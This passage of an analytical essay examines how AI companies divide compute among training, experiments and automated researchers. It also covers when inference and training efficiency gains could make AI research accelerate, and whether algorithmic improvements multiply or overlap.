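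Another large part of compute goes to serving customers. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or roughly 40% of the combined total, on serving customers.

None of these figures shows how much compute goes to automated researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI does not give the current level.

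Spending per person gives a rough idea of how much AI researchers use. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). List prices include a profit margin. If OpenAI's margin were 40%, as Anthropic's was in 2025, the $2,400 would represent about $1,440 of computing costs.

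Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day, the total would be $4.8 million, or 3.5% of OpenAI's daily spending. The heaviest users pull the average above the median, but even three times as much would be about a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget. Assuming fixed hardware isolates the effect of software, but it doesn't describe any leading company today. OpenAI's $50 billion is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

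### Four times the researchers or 1.75 times the experiments

Suppose a company without customers has 12,000 chips and gives 4,000 each to final training, experiments and automated researchers. Its engineers then make inference four times as efficient. The company can keep all 4,000 chips on researchers and run four times as many. Or it can run the old number on 1,000 chips and move the other 3,000 to experiments, which then have:

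(4,000 + 3,000) / 4,000 = 1.75 times as much compute

Adding researchers helps more than adding experiment compute when ideas are scarce and tests need little compute, as in much kernel work. The reverse is true when researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, as may happen in pretraining. If every researcher is waiting for chips, quadrupling their number produces no more results, while 1.75 times the experiment compute could produce 1.75 times the results.

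Most research probably falls between these cases. Let n be the number of researchers and e the amount of experiment compute, both set to 1 before the gain. If they have equal weight, research effort R is:

R = [½ × n^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × e^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily researchers can substitute for experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(n × e), and at σ = 0 effort equals the smaller of n and e. The table shows research effort after the fourfold gain, with 4,000 chips still reserved for final training.

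| σ | Effort with 4 times the researchers | Effort with 1.75 times the experiment compute | Best division | Effort with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.6 times the researchers, 1.6 times the experiments | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 2.7 times the researchers, 1.3 times the experiments | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 4 times the researchers, the same experiments | 2.00 |
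| 2 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 6.4 times the researchers, 0.4 times the experiments | 2.50 |

Cheaper inference means that each researcher needs fewer chips. The company should then move some chips from researchers to experiments if σ is below 1, and from experiments to researchers if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and about zero, therefore imply moving chips in opposite directions.

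If researchers and experiments have equal weight, adding researchers is better. At σ = 1, putting the whole saving into experiments is better than quadrupling the researchers only if researchers have less than about 29% of the weight. With a weight that low, the company should already have been giving researchers fewer chips than experiments.

Other kinds of progress change the division differently. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would free 3,000 of the training chips for experiments or researchers, unless the company used them to train a better model. Experiments that train small models to a fixed standard would also need less compute. A post-training method that makes the model think for longer increases the compute each researcher needs, so the company should give researchers more chips if σ is below 1.

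With Anthropic's 2025 compute split, serving the same customers four times as efficiently would free 30% of all compute, enough to increase research compute by half. But lower costs can also attract more use. OpenAI says demand is growing faster than capacity, so customers might use much of the freed compute.

### Inference inside training

More efficient inference also reduces the compute needed for some training, such as reinforcement learning, where the model generates the attempts it learns from. Generating a token usually takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model trains on every attempt.

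Its share of chip time is larger. A model writes its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time moving parameters in and out of memory. Denain and Wu assume for this reason that reinforcement learning achieves a much smaller fraction of the chips' peak speed than pretraining does. Suppose the chips run at 5% of peak speed while generating and 25% while training. The relative times are:

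generating: 2 / 0.05 = 40

training: 6 / 0.25 = 24

Generation then takes 40/64, or 62.5%, of the time. If the company discards half of the attempts before training, the share rises to 77%. These speeds are illustrative, and the real share also depends on how long the attempts are and how often the model waits for tools.

At 62.5%, a fourfold gain in inference efficiency reduces the cost of reinforcement learning to:

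0.375 + 0.625/4 ≈ 0.53 of what it was

Even free generation would reduce it only to 0.375, because the training step costs the same as before.

This makes moving chips to experiments more attractive. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up half of both final training and experiments in the 12,000-chip example. Final training now needs about 3,060 chips, and the same number of researchers as before needs 1,000. That leaves about 7,940 for experiments, each of which uses 23% less compute on average. The company can therefore run about 2.6 times as many experiments as before, instead of 1.75 times.

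Faster kernels and shorter attempts help with both research and reinforcement learning. Distillation helps mainly with research, because a distilled student can do research with less compute but can't easily replace a larger model that needs to learn from its own attempts. Quantization can help with reinforcement learning, although the model that generates the attempts then differs slightly from the one being trained.

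More efficient inference saves more compute on synthetic pretraining data when a larger model generates the data. In the earlier example, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model added less than 1% to the compute for training a 100-billion-parameter model, so more efficient inference would save almost nothing. Using a 70-billion-parameter model added 23%, and making its inference four times as efficient would reduce total compute by about 14%.

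### Two kinds of efficiency in one model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models training and inference as separate areas of research. Training efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the AI is, while inference efficiency multiplied by inference compute determines how much of that AI a company can run. Making the AI more capable or running more of it speeds up research in both areas, so progress in either one helps the other.

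The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With human labor and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if:

(1 − T) × (1 − I) < x × y

T is the percentage by which 1% more training efficiency raises the speed of progress in training efficiency, both directly and through more capable AI. I is the same measure for inference efficiency, including the effect of running more copies of the AI. The cross-effects are x, the effect of inference efficiency on training research, and y, the effect of training efficiency on inference research. The condition applies when T and I are both below 1, which means neither area could accelerate by itself.

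For example, if T is 0.8 and I is 0.7, the left side is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If x is 0.2 and y is 0.4, the right side is 0.08, which is larger, so progress accelerates even though it would not in either area alone. If x is only 0.1, the right side falls to 0.04 and progress does not accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that x is currently small. They cite an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up nanoGPT training. The agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. If agents quickly exhaust the gains they can find, cheaper inference mostly lets them reach the same plateau for less money. However, the agents' results come from a single run on a heavily optimized task, and a company could spread its agents over many problems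 that nobody has worked on as hard.

If x fell to zero, inference could still get cheaper at an accelerating pace without speeding up training research. The acceleration might be brief, because some inference gains have low limits. For example, kernels that already run at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

### What the condition asks companies to measure

For their main estimate, Cunningham and colleagues return to a simpler model without a separate inference sector. The condition there is a product of three quantities:

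returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to training efficiency > 1

The returns to research are the familiar r. They set r to 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training efficiency grows by one unit in natural logarithms, or 2.7-fold. The remaining quantity, the response of research effort, therefore has to exceed:

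1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional point a model scores has to raise research productivity by about 15%, but the actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Anthropic staff using the later Mythos Preview model reported being about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16).

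Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the response is growing. The comparison also depends on r. The 9% would be enough if r were above about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.89 from counts of language-model papers. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

The division of compute offers another way to estimate the response. If a company spends its money where it helps research most, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI shows how much the AI contributes. The response of research effort is then:

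γ × share of research spending that goes to inference

γ measures how much a better model is worth relative to more copies. Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. If r is 1, acceleration requires inference to account for more than 51% of research spending when γ is 0.3, and even 100% would not be enough when γ is 0.15.

This casts doubt on the 9%, which would mean that inference already takes 29% to 58% of research spending. OpenAI's share is probably much lower, judging by what its researchers use. Either the reported productivity gains are too high, the old estimates of γ are too low, or companies spend less on automated researchers than they should. They could be underspending because agents improved faster than companies could change their plans.

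Cunningham and colleagues list inference's share of research spending as "No data available." They ask companies to publish that share, the shares for staff and experiment compute, the growth of each, and training-efficiency gains at several scales. They also propose a randomized trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A cheaper step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

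### A model that counts only inference compute

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run automated researchers. In the model, a fourfold gain in efficiency therefore always means four times as much automated labor, and more efficient inference doesn't reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues include training compute, and one version of their model also includes experiment compute. But their version with separate training and inference efficiency omits experiments for simplicity and fixes the compute for each use. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute to future research. Neither model therefore lets a company respond to cheaper inference by moving chips from researchers to experiments, so both could understate the value of inference gains to a company whose researchers are waiting for experiments.

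They also differ on whether one kind of progress can make up for another. Tadepalli requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, whereas Cunningham and colleagues add the effects together, so a strong inference loop can compensate for a somewhat weak capability loop. Much of the difference arises because Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, while the elasticities describe a particular moment and can change. If automated labor became so plentiful that tasks only humans can do were the bottleneck, x would fall towards zero and the inference loop would stop helping.

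## Whether gains of different kinds multiply or overlap

If a company makes pretraining three times as efficient and gets a threefold gain from post-training as well, is it nine times better off? The usual theory of algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues describe it, treats improvements as independent, so that the total compute multiplier is the product of the separate ones. But two improvements may partly do the same job, in which case the total is smaller than the product. The total can also be larger, if one improvement makes the other work better. For two improvements, A and B:

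ln(total multiplier) = ln(multiplier of A) + ln(multiplier of B) + interaction

The interaction term is zero if the gains are independent, negative if they overlap and positive if they reinforce each other.

To tell whether the gains from two changes multiply or overlap, researchers need to test the old method, each change alone, and both together. Suppose the old method takes 12 units of compute to reach a certain score. Change A alone cuts this to 4 units (a threefold gain), and change B alone cuts it to 6 (twofold).

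| Outcome | Compute with both changes | Total multiplier | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains multiply | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| They overlap | 3 | 4 | −0.41 |
| They reinforce each other | 1.5 | 8 | +0.29 |

Adding the changes one at a time and measuring the gain from each always gives the right total, but the credit each change gets depends on the order. In the overlapping case, A gives a 3x gain and B only 1.33x if A is added first, while each gives 2x if B is added first.

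Many studies instead start with the finished system and remove one part at a time, which reverses the pattern. In the overlapping case, removing A doubles compute from 3 units to 6, and removing B raises it to 4, a factor of 1.33. The product of these factors is 2.7, less than the true total of 4. In the reinforcing case, the removals raise compute by factors of 4 and 2.7, and the product is 10.7, more than the true total of 8. A product larger than the true total is therefore a sign that the parts depend on each other.

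### Pretraining changes

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small transformers show this pattern. Multiplying the losses from removing four modern components one at a time predicts a total gain of 3.55-fold, but putting back all four old components at once causes only a 1.33-fold loss. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Interactions among four components can be more complicated than those between two, but the comparison suggests that the modern parts suit one another rather than duplicate one another's effects.

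The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues also compare the modern transformer with an LSTM and find a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7-fold. This adds little new evidence, because nearly all of the gap between those two figures comes from the same four components.

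Data and model design show a similar shortfall. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint gain was only about 15-fold, an interaction term of about −1.1. The error bars don't explain the gap, since the low ends of the separate ranges multiply to about 26-fold over the six years and the high end of the joint range is about 20-fold. But these ranges cover only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty about model design is larger.

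They nevertheless call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each model recipe to one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But scores can add up even when compute multipliers don't multiply. Suppose one change adds 8 points and another adds 4, and each doubling of compute is worth 4 points with either change alone. The changes are then worth two doublings and one doubling, so if their gains multiplied, the combined gain would be eightfold. But if together they add 12 points and also make each doubling worth 6, the combined gain is only two doublings, or fourfold. The 15-fold joint result is therefore the relevant one for forecasts that use effective compute.

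### Reinforcement learning on stronger models

Pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to reinforce each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a test in chess, where researchers can control the training data and check every move. The researchers pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and fitted:

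score = f(pretraining error) + g × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute / reference compute)

The function f gives a higher score to models with lower pretraining error. The slope g is the number of points gained from ten times as much reinforcement learning. It rose with the amount of pretraining data (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count). If g were 5 for a lightly pretrained model and 8 for a heavily pretrained one, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would add 10 points to the first and 16 to the second.

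Reinforcement learning's best share of total compute therefore rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics, with steeper gains from reinforcement learning after more pretraining.

This result has limits. On easy puzzles, the stronger models already had nearly perfect scores, so they had less room to improve. Reinforcement learning barely changed the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, and additional pretraining often raised it more. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining rather than its methods. A more efficient method should have the same effect if it works like extra data, but they didn't test that.

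*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a related result from reinforcement learning on early pretraining checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). Checkpoints that solved more problems within a given number of tries also solved more after reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence that pretraining and post-training gains reinforce each other, because a checkpoint that was already ahead can stay ahead without improving more than the others.

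### Quantizing heavily trained models

Overtraining a small model and quantizing it both make inference cheaper. Suppose overtraining lets a developer use half as many parameters, and quantization stores each in 4 bits instead of 16. The model then takes an eighth of the memory. If the smaller model works well only with 8 bits per parameter, it takes a quarter of the memory, because quantization gives a twofold saving instead of a fourfold one.

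Two groups of researchers concluded in 2024 that this overlap gets worse with scale, because models trained on more data lose more quality when quantized. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) dispute the explanation. They examined six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the loss from quantization rose early and then stayed fairly steady over trillions of tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model and is usually lowered towards the end of training.

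Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained 160-million-parameter models, stopping at different points up to 100 billion tokens. The longest run used 625 tokens per parameter, about 30 times the Chinchilla ratio, yet the loss from quantization was similar across runs. Keeping the learning rate higher or averaging several versions of a model reduced this loss. The savings from longer training and from quantization may therefore come close to multiplying if a developer plans for quantization during training. However, the controlled runs were small, and the largest models in the study differed in many ways besides the amount of training data.

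### Scaffolding that newer models no longer need

There is good evidence that gains from scaffolding overlap with gains from better models, at least on familiar tasks. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared elaborate scaffolds with a minimal one that mostly gives the model a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, a scaffold called OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 percentage points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. The newer model had fewer failures left to fix, and OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of them, 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

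In their own experiments on a harder bug-fixing test, the advantage of another elaborate scaffold fell from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's models. The scaffold hardly helped the oldest one, helped the middle ones more, and raised the newest one's score only from 33.7 to 34.3.

The relationship reversed on a more open-ended task, building an entire program from scratch, where only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate scaffold. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't manage the extra complexity, and that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug fixing. Automated research is more like this open-ended work, so the shrinking gains on SWE-bench Verified may be a poor guide to it.

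On the program-building task with Qwen3.7-Max, better file tools alone added 4.6 points, specialized helper agents alone added 5.9, and the complete scaffold added 7.4. The complete scaffold gained less than the 10.5-point sum for tools and helpers, but it also included a component that shortens the model's working history, which by itself lowered the score by 4.9 points. With that loss included, the separate effects sum to 5.6 points, less than the combined gain. Testing only the tools and helpers together would show more clearly whether their gains overlap.

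*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations (2026)* describes experiments in which student models learned to produce a scaffolded teacher's results without the scaffold. Students of the same size never fully matched the teacher. Larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. Some of today's scaffolding gains may therefore reappear as training gains in the next generation of models, without adding to the total.

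*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains when stronger models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose score rose from 0.49 to 0.91 out of 1 with the best scaffold. Gains were smaller for stronger target models, and a scaffold could disrupt things that such a model already did correctly. But scaffolding still produced gains in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), where a small change to an agent's instructions raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 setups. The advantage of developer-built scaffolding also persisted with GPT-5.6 Sol. The instruction change increased token use, however, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the extra computation.

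### Whether the published totals fit together

Multiplying a threefold yearly gain from pretraining by Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold from post-training gives ninefold. This is close to Anson Ho of Epoch AI's guess of tenfold for all training, including post-training. The agreement is only weak evidence that the two gains are independent, because Ho's wide range would also fit a fivefold total from overlapping gains or a 20-fold total from gains that reinforce each other.

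Forethought assumes a much smaller contribution from post-training when it shortens the doubling time from eight or nine months to six. In yearly terms:

six months: 2^(12/6) = 4-fold

eight months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold

nine months: 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5-fold

Post-training therefore multiplies the yearly gain by only about 1.4 (4/2.8) to 1.6 (4/2.5). The table divides other published totals in the same way, using 2.7 as the pretraining factor in every case.

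| Estimate of total software progress | Yearly gain | What remains after dividing by 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's guess | 10-fold | 3.7 |
| Combined index of benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| Forethought's assumption | 4-fold | 1.5 |
| METR's time horizons | 3.5-fold | 1.3 |

The last column includes the interaction between pretraining and post-training, and any errors in either estimate. A total of sixfold implies substantial overlap if post-training alone gives threefold a year, but implies that the gains reinforce each other if post-training gives 1.5-fold. Nobody has measured the post-training rate well enough to tell which is the case.

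The shorter doubling time raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.33 to 1.5, which is consistent with Forethought raising r by a factor of 1.45. If each source instead gave a threefold gain, the growth rate would double, and Forethought's median r would be about 1.65 rather than 1.2. This holds only if research effort grows at the same rate once it includes the people and compute behind post-training.

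Some breakdowns match their totals because the factors were chosen to do so. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. It gives suggested factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizing the code and 8 for better data, which multiply to exactly 600. These are plausible guesses, but if one is too high, another must be too low, and we can't tell from the total which ones are wrong.

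In their revised results, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023, down from 6,930-fold. The usual estimate is 22,000-fold, so the gap has widened to a factor of 6.5.

### How double counting biases the returns

Distillation can make training look far more efficient than it is. Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, a 33-fold saving for almost the same ability. DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, however, and adding BERT's own training compute brings the total to 103%, which eliminates the saving. If ten such models were distilled from BERT and split its training compute equally, each would account for 13% of BERT's compute, a saving of almost eightfold, not counting the compute used to run BERT during distillation.

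Leaving out the teacher raises r only if its contribution grows, since a constant saving doesn't change the growth rate. Suppose that measured efficiency triples every year and that better teachers supply a factor of 1.3 of that. With Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, r falls from 1.28 to 0.97 once the teachers' contribution is removed:

ln(3) / 0.86 ≈ 1.28

ln(3/1.3) / 0.86 ≈ 0.97

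The same problem affects inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in inference compute to distillation from improving frontier models. If so, multiplying that fall by frontier training progress counts some of the same research twice.

Developers can also reduce inference compute by using more compute in training. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are overtrained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. If developers doubled the training compute for their small models every year, inference compute would fall by a factor of 1.4 to 2 each year at the exchange rate described earlier. Dividing the 3.2-fold yearly gain in inference efficiency by that factor would leave a gain of 1.6- to 2.3-fold and lower r for inference from 1.36 to between 0.55 and 0.96.

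Training estimates have the opposite bias, because developers use more compute to overtrain a model than they need to reach the same score. If overtraining increases over time, the estimate of r for training will be too low. Comparing the two uncorrected estimates would make inference research look more productive than it is.

Hardware gains can also be miscounted as software gains. If a company doubles its chips and the fraction of their peak speed that it achieves falls from 60% to 40%, its engineers may restore the 60% with better code. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against counting this as a 1.5-fold software gain. Multiplying that by the doubling of chips would imply three times as much computation as before, when the company can do only twice as much. Counting the recovery also makes r too high for a company with fixed hardware, which would have no such losses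 to recover.

Benchmark gains are hard to divide between data and post-training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge describes reinforcement learning's success as substantially a data breakthrough, because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Suppose better data alone gives a twofold gain, new post-training alone gives a threefold gain, and both together give a fourfold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives sixfold and overstates r by 29% (ln 6 / ln 4), enough to turn a true value of 0.93 into 1.2. To measure the combined gain correctly, a company would have to test each combination of old or new pretraining data with old or new post-training.

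Research effort can also be double counted. The same paid experts may write material for both pretraining and post-training. If an analyst counts them under both, and spending on experts grows faster than other research effort, the analyst will overestimate growth in total effort and underestimate r.
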